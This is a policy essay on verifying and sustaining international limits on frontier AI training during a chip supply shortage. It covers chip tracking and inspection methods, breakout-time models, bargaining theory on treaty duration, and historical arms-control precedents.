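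*AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, an essay defending Plan A, says the plan would require chip buyers to register with their government, accept inspections and get permission before reselling a chip. The essay compares this to US regulation of addictive medicines such as Xanax, with the advantage that there are fewer chip factories than drug factories. A resale rule would matter more if the supply of new chips stopped than under Plan A, where most chips come straight from the factory.

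### How many existing chips inspectors could find

Koopmanschap and Barten counted 20.2 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI had traced 78 percent of them (15.7 million) to named companies, but had located only 15 percent (about 3 million) in particular buildings. Its July 2026 count of very large sites covered about 27 percent. Both location figures come from searches limited to large sites, so a government that also searched for smaller ones should locate more chips.

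"Traced" overstates what is known about the 78 percent, because Epoch AI's figures are estimates and nobody has checked serial numbers. The data also show who owns the chips, but not who uses them or where they are. OpenAI and Anthropic, for instance, rent nearly all of their chips from cloud companies.

Concentrated ownership makes AI chips easier to count. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Honest declarations from these five companies would therefore cover most of the world's AI compute. But the declared chips would be mostly American-owned, so the US government would learn little about what China has.

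Undeclared chips are generally easier to find in large data centres than in small ones. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that is unusual for a building of its size, so satellites can usually detect it. In the study that Koopmanschap and Barten rely on, a program for classifying satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. The table combines Koopmanschap and Barten's conclusions with the earlier training arithmetic.

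| H100-equivalents at one site | Largest run in 100 days | Could outsiders find it, if nobody was hiding it? |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP | Very unlikely |
| 1,000 | 3.5 × 10^24 | Difficult |
| 10,000 | 3.5 × 10^25 | Usually |
| 100,000 | 3.5 × 10^26 | Yes |

A ceiling of 10^27 FLOP is fairly safe from a single undeclared site, because breaking it in 100 days would take a site about thirty times the size that satellites can usually detect. The ceilings of 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP are less safe. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents could exceed the 10^24 ceiling in about a month, and there may be thousands of data centres of roughly that size. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, compared with 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts.

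The threshold of 10,000 rests on one analysis of public information, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. But it applies only if nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out that a state could hide sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the upper end would be difficult to keep secret. Developers may also learn to train one model across several small sites.

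For these reasons, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips more than searching for the buildings that house them. Tracking works best when inspectors can register chips at the factory. If supply stopped, every chip would already have left the factory, so inspectors would have to trace them from old sales records.

Inspectors could at least ignore phones and ordinary computers. The essay defending Plan A reports that the largest successful decentralised training run so far reached about 0.1 percent of frontier scale, and it used AI chips. Plan A estimates that training one frontier model on consumer devices would take 5 to 10 percent of the world's phones and computers, which no government could assemble in secret.

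### Undeclared chips matter less in a growing stock

Koopmanschap and Barten think about a million H100-equivalents might remain unaccounted for after a thorough search of ownership records. That is 5 percent of a base of 20 million. The table shows what happens to that share if the base doubles every year and inspectors track all the new chips, and what happens if supply stops and 10 percent of all chips fail each year.

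| Years after the count | Growing base | Undeclared share | Base in a supply stop | Undeclared share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 million | 5 percent | 20 million | 5 percent |
| 1 | 40 million | 2.5 percent | 18 million | 5 percent |
| 2 | 80 million | 1.25 percent | 16.2 million | 5 percent |

Undeclared chips would become a smaller share of the total if the stock kept growing and the new chips were tracked. If supply stopped, their share would stay the same, because declared and undeclared chips wear out at the same rate. A government worried that its rival might use hidden chips to get ahead would therefore have some reason to prefer a growing stock that it could track.

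For enforcing a ceiling, however, the number of undeclared chips matters more than their share. A million H100-equivalents could perform 3.5 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days whether the declared base was 20 million or 80 million. Barnett makes the same point about chips that spread beyond governments' reach. Growth also lowers the undeclared share only if tracking is very good, and even then the number of undeclared chips can rise. If inspectors missed 1 percent of the 60 million chips added over two years, the undeclared stock would grow from 1 million to 1.6 million, even as its share fell to 2 percent.

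If the supply of new chips stopped, nobody could easily replace hidden chips that inspectors found, so a patient search would make lasting progress. For example, if intelligence agencies found a fifth of the undeclared chips each year and a tenth of the others failed, a hidden stock of one million would shrink to about 370,000 in three years. The discovery rate is invented for illustration.

Barnett describes two obstacles that would remain. Governments that expect a ban may stockpile chips beforehand, and those that expect a shortage have an ordinary economic reason to do the same. The largest hidden stocks might therefore predate the negotiations. Governments may also refuse to let rivals count the chips in military data centres.

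Plan A calls its licensed and audited data centres "whitesites". Auditors in the chip factories would make sure that new chips also went there. The 1.5 percent of chips that the two governments fail to trace would come to about 600,000 H100-equivalents at the mid-2026 level, enough for 2 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days. The AI Futures Project calculates in *Introducing Plan A* that a state would need more than a decade to turn those chips into a decisive advantage. The declared data centres keep growing under the plan, so the estimate would need redoing for a supply stop, which would end that growth.

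### Checking what declared chips do

Once inspectors have located the chips, they still need to know whether the chips are serving customers or training a forbidden model. The simplest method is to visit in person to count chips, read serial numbers, test that the equipment works and install cameras to show that nothing leaves. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says governments could begin such visits immediately. Scher and colleagues would give inspectors continuing physical access at first because other methods are not ready.

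Avellar and Grunewald rate inspection visits as highly effective but too laborious for routine use on American exports. Visits are also fallible. In a 2026 indictment they cite, of three men linked to the server maker Super Micro, prosecutors allege that smugglers hid missing servers by staging an inspection.

Instruments could do some of the inspectors' work. Inspectors could learn a good deal about what a data centre is doing from a recording of its traffic, because a training run makes thousands of chips exchange large amounts of data, while a model answering questions sends out mostly text. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, estimates that devices recording traffic between a data centre and the outside world would add less than 0.01 percent to its cost, or under $1 million for a $10 billion data centre. Recording traffic between the chips inside would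 add 0.2 to 1.5 percent, or $20 million to $150 million, and would probably have to rely on samples. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway device for the outside connection, but the design is only schematic so far.

Power use is another, less intrusive clue to what chips are doing. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses recordings of the current drawn by Nvidia H200s during training, serving and other work. Some recordings include training hidden inside work declared as serving, which is what inspectors would need to detect under a treaty. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says power measurements alone are unlikely to reliably expose violations by a well-resourced state.

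Inspectors could get stronger evidence by rerunning some of the chips' computations. The operator would record everything its chips do. Inspectors would pick entries at random, repeat those computations on a computer that both sides trust, and compare the results. If the results match and the records account for nearly all the chips' time, too little time is left for a forbidden training run.

The share of a site's computing capacity that its operator would have to account for depends on the training ceiling. A site with 100,000 H100-equivalents can perform about 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days. To show that it had not completed a training run of 10^25 FLOP, its operator would have to account for all but 2.9 percent of that capacity. Under a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP, the allowance falls to 0.3 percent. The allowance would have to be even smaller if several sites could combine their unexplained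 capacity.

Random sampling keeps the checking manageable. If 2.9 percent of the entries were false, and a false entry always failed when rerun, then 100 checks would catch at least one about 95 percent of the time. At 0.3 percent, inspectors would need about 1,000 checks for similar confidence. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes a system that combines this sampling with network taps and reruns the chosen work on isolated computers. The remaining difficulty is building a computer that neither side suspects of leaking secrets or faking results.

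Finally, technology in or beside the chips could help inspectors check where they are and how they are used. The time a chip takes to respond to signals from trusted servers shows roughly where it is. Avellar and Grunewald think American officials could have this working within about a year, although it does not help while chips are in transit or in a warehouse. A more ambitious design puts a second processor beside the AI chip, in a tamper-detecting case, to record or restrict what the chip does.

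A supply stop would make features built into new chips much less useful. If the installed base grew 2.5 times a year and every new chip had such a feature, 60 percent of the world's compute would have it after one year and 84 percent after two. If factories stopped, engineers would instead have to fit devices to chips already in data centres, although the number of chips to equip would at least be fixed.

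If none of these methods satisfied the other side, the owners could switch their chips off and let foreign inspectors confirm it. Koopmanschap and Barten regard shutdown as the reliable last resort. It would be costly in a shortage, because customers would already be competing for working chips.

### How long the preparation would take

| Method | State of readiness |
|---|---|
| Inspectors and cameras | Ready, if governments grant access |
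| Location from response times | About a year for export controls; a treaty may need more secure chips |
| Recording network traffic | The parts exist; engineers still have to secure and combine them |
| Rerunning declared work | Needs computers that both sides trust |
| Tamper-proof processors beside existing chips | One version might take under two years to design and test |
| New chips with full verification built in | Several years, if it works at all |

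Estimates of how soon a complete verification system could be ready vary. *Introducing Plan A* says the technology needs one to two years. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford report, says governments could verify rules on data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. The UN Scientific Advisory Board found that experts disagreed much more about verification built into chips. Some expected production at scale in two years for tens of millions of dollars, while others thought such verification was impossible between rival states.

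Those timelines start only when somebody funds the work. IFP has recommended that the American government and industry form a consortium to build test sites and a fully verifiable data centre, but these are still proposals. New chip factories take two to four years to build, so if a disaster stopped supply, governments that began at once might have much of the equipment ready before large numbers of new chips arrived. They probably would not if they first waited a year or two to see how the shortage developed.

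### Checking limits on research

Scher and colleagues would restrict some AI research as well as training, but counting chips does little to enforce the limits on research. Researchers can develop many new algorithms on fewer than eight H100s, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster that small.

Scher lists 28 ways to check compliance with research limits, many of which rely on people. Perhaps only tens of thousands of researchers can advance the frontier, and some of them would know about a secret project. Governments could reward whistleblowers, as the American securities regulator does with 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects. It has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Governments could also interview researchers and station auditors inside AI companies, much as American regulators have kept resident inspectors at nuclear power plants since 1978.

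Short-notice inspections have a less encouraging precedent. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand one at any site in another member state, which has no right to refuse, but no member has ever demanded one. A right to inspect may deter cheating even if it is never used, but states may also consider it too provocative to use.

Monitoring chips could still make secret research less useful. A laboratory that discovers a better method on eight chips needs many more to train a frontier model with it. Inspectors could review the code of every large training run on declared chips for methods that nobody had published or declared. This would work better in a supply stop, because a secret laboratory could not easily assemble a large cluster of its own.

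The approach weakens as AI systems take over research, because a secret project then needs fewer people who might talk and depends mainly on chips. Scher therefore considers undeclared data centres the hardest problem for research limits too. He also notes that whistleblower schemes and interviews could start soon, while most methods of checking chip use need more development.

### What inspectors would learn

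Even perfect instruments would leave a problem that the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman describe in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020). Inspectors must see enough to be sure a state is complying, but what they see may also help its rival to attack or overtake it. An agreement is possible only if

access needed to detect cheating ≤ access the state can safely allow

Coe and Vaynman argue that this condition is usually not met, and that this is why states so often arm at great expense when both sides would be better off holding back. Their cases include Iraq after the Gulf War, the great powers between the world wars, and the Cold War superpowers.

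Even a count of AI chips can be sensitive. The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that the location or capacity of a data centre may reveal other strategic information. Inspectors who check what the chips are computing might also learn how a company trains its models.

Engineers can reduce the access that inspectors need. A sealed meter could report only energy use and traffic, and a chip could prove which country it is in without revealing the building. The Board also suggests neutral data centres that the parties build and guard together. If the supply of new chips stopped, the chips for these centres would have to come out of existing data centres.

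If the supply of new chips stopped, inspectors would need less access to factories and deliveries, which would make agreement easier. But a list of chip sites would become more dangerous to hand over. The list would stay accurate for years, instead of soon going out of date as it does in a fast-growing market, and a country could not replace chips destroyed in an attack on the sites. Governments would worry about this most if a war over Taiwan had caused the shortage.

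One compromise would be to inspect civilian data centres and exempt military ones, but the exemption would have to be very small. If the United States exempted 5 percent of its estimated 28.8 million H100-equivalents, those 1.4 million could complete a training run of about 5 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days, five times the loosest ceiling proposed.

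## How chip growth sets the time available to answer cheating

Finding a secret training programme helps only if there is still time to respond. The Iran nuclear deal aimed to keep Iran at least a year away from a bomb, so that other governments could react if it cheated. *AI breakout time*, an essay from September 2026, proposes designing an AI pause the same way, with limits on models and chip stocks set so that a secret project would need two to three years to reach dangerous capabilities. Having fewer chips would lengthen that time, while better algorithms would shorten it. The essay suggests, for instance, that pausing at a more capable model might be as safe as pausing at a weaker one if states held half as many chips.

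By this reasoning, a chip shortage should give governments more time to respond to a breakout. The most detailed treatment of the problem is Gan's (2026) *Agreements Have a Clock*, which presents a mathematical model of a leader and a follower whose data centres keep growing during a pause.

### Why a later breakout catches up sooner

In the model, both countries stop research that would make their AI systems more capable but continue safety research. If the follower cheats, it advances both through its own research and by copying what the leader has already discovered.

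follower's monthly progress = own research + δ × gap between the two countries

Here δ is the share of the gap that copying closes each month, about 10.6 percent. As the follower gets closer, it has less left to copy and slows down. A follower six months behind therefore needs 12 months, not six, to catch up with a leader that has stopped.

Both numbers come from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which puts the American lead at four to eight months and guesses that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. To fit these numbers, Gan's model starts with 81 percent of the follower's progress coming from copying, a share that nobody has measured.

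The follower's own research speeds up as it gets more chips. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that four times the compute makes research twice as fast, so research capacity doubles every year. A follower that starts cheating a year into the pause has the same models as on the first day and is just as far behind, but does research twice as fast.

| Month in which the follower starts cheating | Months until it catches up |
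|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 |
| 6 | 10.3 |
| 12 | 8.6 |
| 18 | 7.1 |
| 24 | 5.7 |

These times are how long the leader has to respond to cheating. A rule requiring inspectors to detect cheating within a year would be adequate on the first day but not later. If the follower started cheating at month 12 and inspectors found out ten months later, the inspectors would have met their deadline, but the follower would already have been ahead for over a month.

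### What both sides will pay for monitoring

Gan next asks whether two governments would choose to keep such a pause going, which depends on how each values the possible outcomes. In the main example, each country values mutual restraint at 2.5, a successful breakout at 3.2 and an open race at 1.0. Staying paused while the rival advances is worth only 0.6, so a government that discovers cheating in time will restart its own programme, and both end up racing.

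Monitoring has to make cheating a bad bet. Let m be the average number of times a month that monitoring would expose a secret programme, and w the response window in months. The chance that a cheater escapes detection for the whole window is e^(−mw). Cheating doesn't pay if

m ≥ ξ/w, where ξ = ln[(3.2 − 1.0)/(2.5 − 1.0)] ≈ 0.383

The symbol ξ represents how tempting a breakout is compared with cooperation. A shorter window requires more monitoring because inspectors have less time to find cheating.

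Monitoring also has to be worth its price. In the example it costs each country 27 × m, and cooperation is worth 1.5 more than racing, so neither will pay for it unless

m ≤ 1.5/27 ≈ 0.056

Both conditions can hold only while the response window is at least 0.383/0.0556, or about 6.9 months. The follower's catch-up time falls to this length at month 18.9. After that, monitoring could still deter cheating but would cost more than the agreement was worth to either country.

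How long cooperation lasts depends heavily on the cost of monitoring. At half the cost, cooperation would last until month 31.8 of the example's 36-month pause, while at twice the cost the countries would never start. If the leader needed two months to restart its programme, it could sustain the agreement only until month 10.9. Cooperation would also end at month 10.9 if there were no restart delay but chip growth were faster, with compute doubling every three months instead of six.

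Gan also finds that requiring the follower to do as much safety research as the leader would extend the agreement without any change to the chips. Cooperation would be safer and therefore worth more to both. In the example, the agreement would last until month 25.5.

Monitoring just strong enough to deter cheating might not satisfy a defence ministry. At the start of the pause, it would catch only 32 percent of breakouts in time, and the other 68 percent would succeed. It would still deter cheating because a country would lose much more by being caught than it would gain by succeeding. To hold the chance of a successful breakout to 10 percent, a government would need about 0.19 findings a month, roughly three and a half times what either country in the example would pay for.

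### What slower chip growth would change

Gan gives a simpler formula for two countries with equal capability and equal compute. Neither has to catch up, so cheating succeeds if it produces a decisive lead. The time available to answer is

window = (1/γ) ln[1 + (e^(γΔ) − 1)e^(−γd)]

where

- d is the month of the pause in which cheating starts;
- Δ is the size of a decisive lead, in months of full-speed progress from the start of the pause;
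- γ is the monthly growth rate of research capacity, which is half the growth rate of compute;
- e is about 2.718, and ln is the logarithm to that base.

Suppose a lead of 12 months is decisive. At Gan's growth rate, γ is about 0.058 and e^(γΔ) is 2. The window for answering cheating is 12 months at the start of the pause. It shrinks to (1/0.058) × ln(1.5), or 7.0 months, by month 12 and reaches the critical 6.9 months at month 12.4.

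The table applies the formula to other growth rates. Only the row for fourfold growth comes from Gan; the rest are new calculations that keep the same payoffs and monitoring costs.

| Growth of compute in a year | Window at month 12 | Window at month 24 | Cooperation ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 times (doubling every three months) | 4.8 months | 1.5 months | Month 7.8 |
| 4 times (Gan's assumption) | 7.0 | 3.9 | Month 12.4 |
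| 2.6 times | 8.1 | 5.3 | Month 16.6 |
| 2 times (half Gan's growth rate) | 8.9 | 6.5 | Month 21.9 |
| None | 12.0 | 12.0 | The window never closes |

Halving the growth rate thus makes cooperation last about nine months longer. Stopping growth extends cooperation far more, because the window no longer shrinks. If a tenth of all chips failed each year and nobody replaced them, the window would lengthen slightly, to 13.4 months by month 24.

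These estimates are cautious in one respect, because the formula measures a decisive lead in months, and a month brings less progress when chip growth is slower. If a decisive lead were instead the fixed amount of progress that Gan's growth rate produces in 12 months, halving the rate would extend cooperation to month 28.4. With no growth, the window would stay at 17.3 months.

Actual growth is already slower than Gan assumes. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025. At that rate, cooperation would end in month 14.8. At 2.6 times a year, the latest rate in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, it would end in month 16.6. So even if the shortage caused all of that slowdown, it added less than two months. Sales of new computing power may have slowed further since 2024, but Epoch AI says the signs of this are not statistically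 significant and may only reflect a lull between chip generations.

A shortage could also help by making a race more expensive. In Gan's example, developing frontier AI costs each country 0.8. Raising that cost to 1.0 makes racing and breaking out less attractive. The critical window then falls from 6.9 months to 4.1, and in the main example cooperation lasts beyond month 30. This is a bigger gain than any plausible slowdown in chip growth would bring in a tight market.

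But the gain disappears if development costs too much. Deterrence relies on each country's threat to restart its own programme if it catches its rival cheating. With Gan's numbers, restarting is worthwhile only if development costs less than 1.2. Above that, a government would rather stay paused even after discovering a breakout. Its rival would know this, so no amount of monitoring would deter cheating. A severe shortage could therefore undermine an agreement that a moderate one would strengthen, unless governments kept enough chips in reserve to restart cheaply.

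### When the shortage hits the leader harder

The analysis so far assumes that a shortage slows both countries equally. Gan's results for more similar rivals show why this assumption matters. In the next table, the follower is still six months behind but has more chips, so it relies less on copying. The first column shows Gan's research speeds converted into compute using the same square-root rule.

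| Follower's research compute, as a share of the leader's | Catch-up time at the start | Cooperation ends |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 percent (main example) | 12.0 months | Month 18.9 |
| 7 percent | 9.1 | Month 8.0 |
| 18 percent | 7.6 | Month 2.5 |
| 50 percent | 6.0 | It never starts |
| 100 percent | 4.4 | It never starts |

A follower with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example. Copying gets harder as the gap closes, but a follower with plenty of chips does not depend on copying.

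The follower in the main example is much weaker than China appears to be. China has about 14 percent as much AI compute as the United States, which would put it between the second and third rows, with cooperation ending between month 2.5 and month 8. That range is probably too pessimistic, because it assumes that Chinese chips are as useful for frontier research as American ones, and DeepSeek's difficulties with Huawei's chips suggest they are not. Still, month 18.9 looks optimistic for these two countries.

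In the model, the time a follower needs to catch up depends on its own chips and on how far behind its AI models are. A shortage that takes chips from the leader therefore does not necessarily shorten the response window. If the leader lost half its chips on the first day of a pause, the follower would not catch up any sooner.

A shortage that hits the leader harder can shorten the time available to answer cheating in two other ways. The follower may keep adding chips during the pause. And if the shortage began before the pause, the leader will have developed its models more slowly, so it will enter the pause with a smaller lead. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick expect that losing Taiwan's factories would slow American AI enough for China to catch up or even pull ahead.

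The table below shows estimates of this effect based on the chip stocks used earlier, 28.8 million H100-equivalents in the United States and 4 million in China. The times are all too long because they use the square-root rule and ignore copying. Comparisons between rows are more reliable than the times themselves.

| China's chips during the pause | American lead in models | Time to answer a breakout at the start | Time to answer after two years |
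|---|---|---|---|
| Grow 2.6 times a year | 6 months | 11.3 months | 5.0 months |
| Stay at 4 million | 6 months | 14.3 | 14.3 |
| Grow by 1 million a year | 6 months | 13.4 | 11.3 |
| Grow by 1 million a year | 3 months | 7.3 | 6.1 |

The second row shows a supply stop that affects both countries, which gives the United States the most time. In the third, China's own factories keep working, and the time available shrinks slowly. The last row adds a shortage that had already halved the American lead before the pause began. The United States would then start with barely more than the critical 6.9 months and have less than that two years later.

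In a tight market, the benchmark depends on how fast China can get chips. If China's stock would otherwise have grown by a factor of 2.6 each year, even the third row is a large improvement for the United States. But under the more pessimistic forecasts of Chinese output, China would add only about 1 million H100-equivalents a year anyway. In that case, a shortage that stopped the American stock from growing but did not affect Chinese production would give the United States no extra time.

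In that case, China would have more time to answer an American breakout, because that time depends on American chips. But Gan's condition has to hold for both countries, so an agreement lasts only until one of them is no longer deterred. Cooperation between two equal rivals would still end at month 12.4 if one side's chips were frozen while the other's grew fourfold a year.

The leader could also try to lengthen its window by slowing the follower. Gan finds that halving the growth of the follower's research capacity raises its initial catch-up time from 12 months to 13.3, while halving the rate of copying raises it to 14.9. Better security at American laboratories might therefore gain more time than chip controls. But these figures apply to the first day of a pause, before slower growth has had time to add up.

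### Whether more chips have to mean less time

Some supporters of a pause want the chip stock to keep growing. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the plan's authors, gives two reasons. Chips are easier to guard than algorithms, so progress from extra compute is less likely to leak to a secret project than progress from better methods. Extra compute would also let developers use safer but less efficient designs.

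According to the essay, though, the same chips would be dangerous if the deal collapsed. The AI Futures Project calls them "dry tinder" because they could make AI development very fast once the parties went back to racing. Plan A would therefore put each side's new data centres close to its rival, with American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. If the agreement failed, neither country could defend its chips there, so each would destroy its own before the other could seize them. Both would then fall back on smaller stores of chips, agreed in advance to reflect the balance of power before the deal.

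If that worked, new chips would add little to what a country could do after leaving the agreement, so growth in the chip supply need not shorten the time available to respond. Both governments would need great confidence to place some of their most valuable equipment within their rival's reach. A supply stop would avoid this problem because there would be no new chips to place.

Good inspections would also weaken the link between chip growth and the response window. Gan's follower puts its normal research programme into a breakout, but if inspectors were watching its declared data centres, it might have to rely on hidden chips. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* cites a median estimate that a well-run Chinese secret project could divert about 0.5 percent of the world's compute. At the mid-2026 level, that is 200,000 H100-equivalents.

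By the method used for the last table, a project of that size would need more than five years to erase a six-month American lead if its stock of chips stayed constant. If the stock grew by a factor of 2.6 each year, a project that began at the start of the pause would need 32 months, and one that began two years later would need 17. All three times are well above 6.9 months. Chip growth is therefore most dangerous when a country can use its declared data centres for a breakout without anyone noticing.

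A secret project could still progress much faster than this by copying published research. Plan A would publish most AI research, and the essay estimates that a secret project could then use 38 percent of all the progress made under the agreement. It puts the chance that such a project would, within ten years, overtake the parties to the agreement or come close enough to force them to respond at around 20 percent.

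### How far to trust the dates

The finding that the window shrinks is fairly robust. If capability is frozen while research capacity keeps growing, a breakout that starts later will take less time to succeed, whatever the exact numbers. The month in which cooperation ends is much less certain, because it depends on payoffs and monitoring costs that Gan chose for illustration and says are not supported by evidence.

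Small changes in the payoffs can have large effects. The main example assumes that each country would expect half of the control from an open race. If the leader instead expected 60 percent, the follower would have less to gain from cooperating and be harder to deter, so the agreement would last only until month 2.9.

Greater fear of AI makes governments want a pause more, but it can also make them less willing to enforce one. The payoffs in the main example imply a 40 percent chance of catastrophe in an open race, but Gan's simulation of one gives 80 percent. With the simulated risks, a leader that caught its rival cheating would at first prefer to stay paused, because racing would be too dangerous. Its threat to restart becomes believable only after about six months of safety research, and cooperation is possible only between month 6.1 and month 10.4. In a milder version, where a race carries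 a 28 percent risk, cooperation is worth so little that it ends almost immediately.

In the model, being overtaken also counts as losing. In Gan's simulation, a follower that cheated from the first day would overtake the paused leader, but the leader would still be the first to develop AI that surpasses human experts in every field, because it does research much faster once it restarts. In that case, a breakout is worth attempting only if a temporary lead is useful in itself, for example to carry out a cyberattack or extract concessions.

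The model includes the money spent on monitoring but not the secrets it exposes. Coe and Vaynman's work on arms control suggests that exposing secrets can matter more than the expense. If each government valued the secrets it exposed as highly as the money it spent on monitoring, the effective price of monitoring would double, and in the main example neither would sign. Even a supply stop would not change that. By Gan's equations, it would lengthen the leader's initial response window from 12 months to about 15. But the follower's window for answering a breakout by the leader, which Gan sets at 12 months, would still be shorter than the 13.8 months that both countries need at the doubled price.

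## Whether limits agreed in a shortage would survive the recovery of chip supply

A state gives up least by limiting training while chips are scarce, and it gives up more as supply recovers. Both governments know this when they sign, so each has to judge whether the other will still comply after the shortage ends.

Under a ceiling of 10^27 FLOP per run, China would give up about 0.7v with its chips of mid-2026, where v is the value of a tenfold increase in the compute of its largest run. That loss would stay roughly level while factories made no new chips. Once China's compute was growing 2.5-fold a year again, the loss would rise by 0.4v a year and double in less than two years.

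A short shortage would therefore do little to make a long treaty easier to agree. If growth never paused, China would lose 2.7v on average over ten years under the ceiling. A supply stop in the first year would reduce the average loss to 2.3v, and one lasting five years would reduce it to 1.2v. In a tight market the loss would rise from the start, so governments would notice the end of the shortage less, but they would also have gained less from the shortage.

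### How chip output would return

If a blockade had stopped shipments without damaging any factories, production might restart within months. Wrecked factories would take much longer to replace. Building one usually takes two to four years, which CNAS attributes mainly to the clean rooms, the dust-free halls where chips are made.

Manufacturers can add some capacity faster. TSMC is converting part of its 5-nanometre capacity to 3 nanometres, according to Evertiq's *TSMC to build another 3nm fab in Tainan* (2026). But if governments had decommissioned all existing AI chips and the supply chain behind them, Scher and colleagues think a country might need a decade or more to build the infrastructure for a breakout.

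A disaster in Taiwan could also destroy the plants that were meant to relieve the shortage. In September, TSMC was building 13 plants in Taiwan and five or six abroad, according to AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's 20-Fab Boom Strains AI Supply* (2026). TSMC's forecast of the equipment it would need had nearly doubled in six months, and its suppliers were not ready. After a disaster, several countries would order the same machines at once.

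The first new chips would probably go to American companies. They already hold many of the reservations for TSMC's future output, and more of that output will be made in the United States. *TSMC boosts US investment by US$100B* (Chen, 2026) reports that TSMC plans new capacity with its customers and their customers.

An uneven recovery would endanger the agreement most. Suppose a supply stop left the American lead in chips at 7.2 to 1. If American supply recovered a year before China's and the American stock grew 2.5 times, the lead would reach 18 to 1. If instead only China's factories were working and they added a million H100-equivalents, the lead would fall to 5.8 to 1. Either way, the state that recovered first would gain more by leaving the agreement, and its rival would have less time to respond. The rival might foresee this and leave first. If both recovered together, each could still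 respond to the other's departure by resuming its own training.

### Longer agreements are easier to enforce but harder to negotiate

Governments usually have to choose among several possible agreements before they can enforce one. *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon 1998) models the two steps together. In the model, two states prefer either of two deals to no deal, but they disagree about which is better. Each holds out, even though delay harms it, until one gives in. After they agree, either can cheat for a while before the other notices.

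The longer the states expect the agreement to last, the more each would lose by cheating. But better terms are also worth more if they will apply for longer, so each state holds out longer to get them. Earlier theorists had stressed only the first effect, which helps cooperation.

In Fearon's equations, a discount rate represents how little states care about the future. If both expect the limit to collapse when the shortage ends, that rate is roughly one divided by D, the expected length of the shortage in years. Then

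average delay before agreement = D × s/(2k)

longest detection time at which cheating does not pay = D × ln[(a + k)/a]

where, for each year,

- s is the difference in value between the better deal and the worse one;
- k is what a state loses by having no agreement instead of the worse deal;
- a is what a state stuck with the worse deal gains by cheating undetected.

In one of Fearon's examples, k is five times s. The table uses that ratio and assumes that a is ten times s.

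| Expected length of the shortage | Average delay before agreement | Longest detection time at which cheating does not pay |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 1.2 months | 5 months |
| Five years | 6 months | 24 months |

In a one-year shortage, governments should agree quickly, but inspectors would have to catch cheating within five months, probably before most of their equipment was ready. In a five-year shortage, inspectors would have two years, but governments would argue for longer about terms such as the ratio between their chip stocks. The delays come from the model's slowest outcomes. Inspectors would probably have less time than these figures suggest, because a cheater could keep its lead after the shortage ended.

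If the governments wanted the limit to last indefinitely, the length of the shortage would matter much less to the bargaining. With Fearon's discount rate of 10 percent a year, the average delay is a year. Recovery would also make the limit harder to enforce. If plentiful chips made racing cheaper, so that k fell from five times s to twice s, the longest safe detection time would fall by more than half.

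Fearon thinks the American government held out in this way during the 1950s. In 1955 John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state, wrote that the Soviet economy could not match American arms output forever, and that the United States should not give up this bargaining power for little in return. A government that expected to get the first chips after a shortage might reason similarly and refuse to sign.

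Fearon's model allows only two deals. He concedes that the theoretical answer is unclear when states can offer each other many compromises, and a temporary agreement is one such compromise.

### Agreements with an end date

*Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment* (Koremenos, 2019) argues that an end date can make a promise more credible. A state that would eventually abandon permanent terms may still find it worthwhile to keep the same terms for a few years. Most of the 234 agreements in the paper's sample from the United Nations Treaty Series had a limited duration, and such agreements were more common where outside events could easily change who benefited from them.

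Her main example is the International Coffee Agreement of 1962, which gave each exporting country a quota. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large shares, while many African countries, whose production was growing fast, wanted quotas that could change. Because the agreement was temporary, both groups could accept it. Governments changed the quotas in 1968, 1976 and 1983, and by 1983 Brazil's share had fallen from 39.2 to 30.8 percent.

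The United States' position is somewhat like Brazil's, and China hopes its own will be like that of the African growers. A temporary limit would let both sign even if they disagreed about who would recover faster, since neither would have to accept the other's forecast permanently.

States also need to learn how an agreement is working before they renegotiate it. Koremenos models this learning formally in *Loosening the Ties that Bind*, where renegotiation is less attractive when variation in results obscures who is really gaining. States would learn little about the long-run balance of gains from a few months of erratic chip deliveries, so a review should probably wait until new factories had been running for a while. But waiting would leave the old terms in force just as they became burdensome.

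The comparison with coffee is weakest on the consequences of failed talks. Exporters could sell too much coffee for a year and then agree on new quotas, but a state that trained a far more capable model between two AI agreements could not undo the training.

### The nuclear test moratorium of 1958 to 1961

The moratorium on nuclear testing shows how a temporary halt can fail. The moratorium was not caused by a shortage, so it is evidence only about whether governments will keep up a halt that their own armed forces want to end.

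In August 1958 President Eisenhower offered to stop testing for one year if the Soviet Union and Britain did the same. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) describes how all three countries carried out last-minute tests in September and October, before talks on a permanent ban began. The Soviet Union had a reason to delay because it was behind. Its ambassador to the United Nations said it would keep testing until it reached rough parity with the United States and Britain for that year, according to TIME's *The Atom Nuclear Tests Stop*. Dulles relayed a theory that Soviet scientists had learned how far behind they were at a technical conference that summer.

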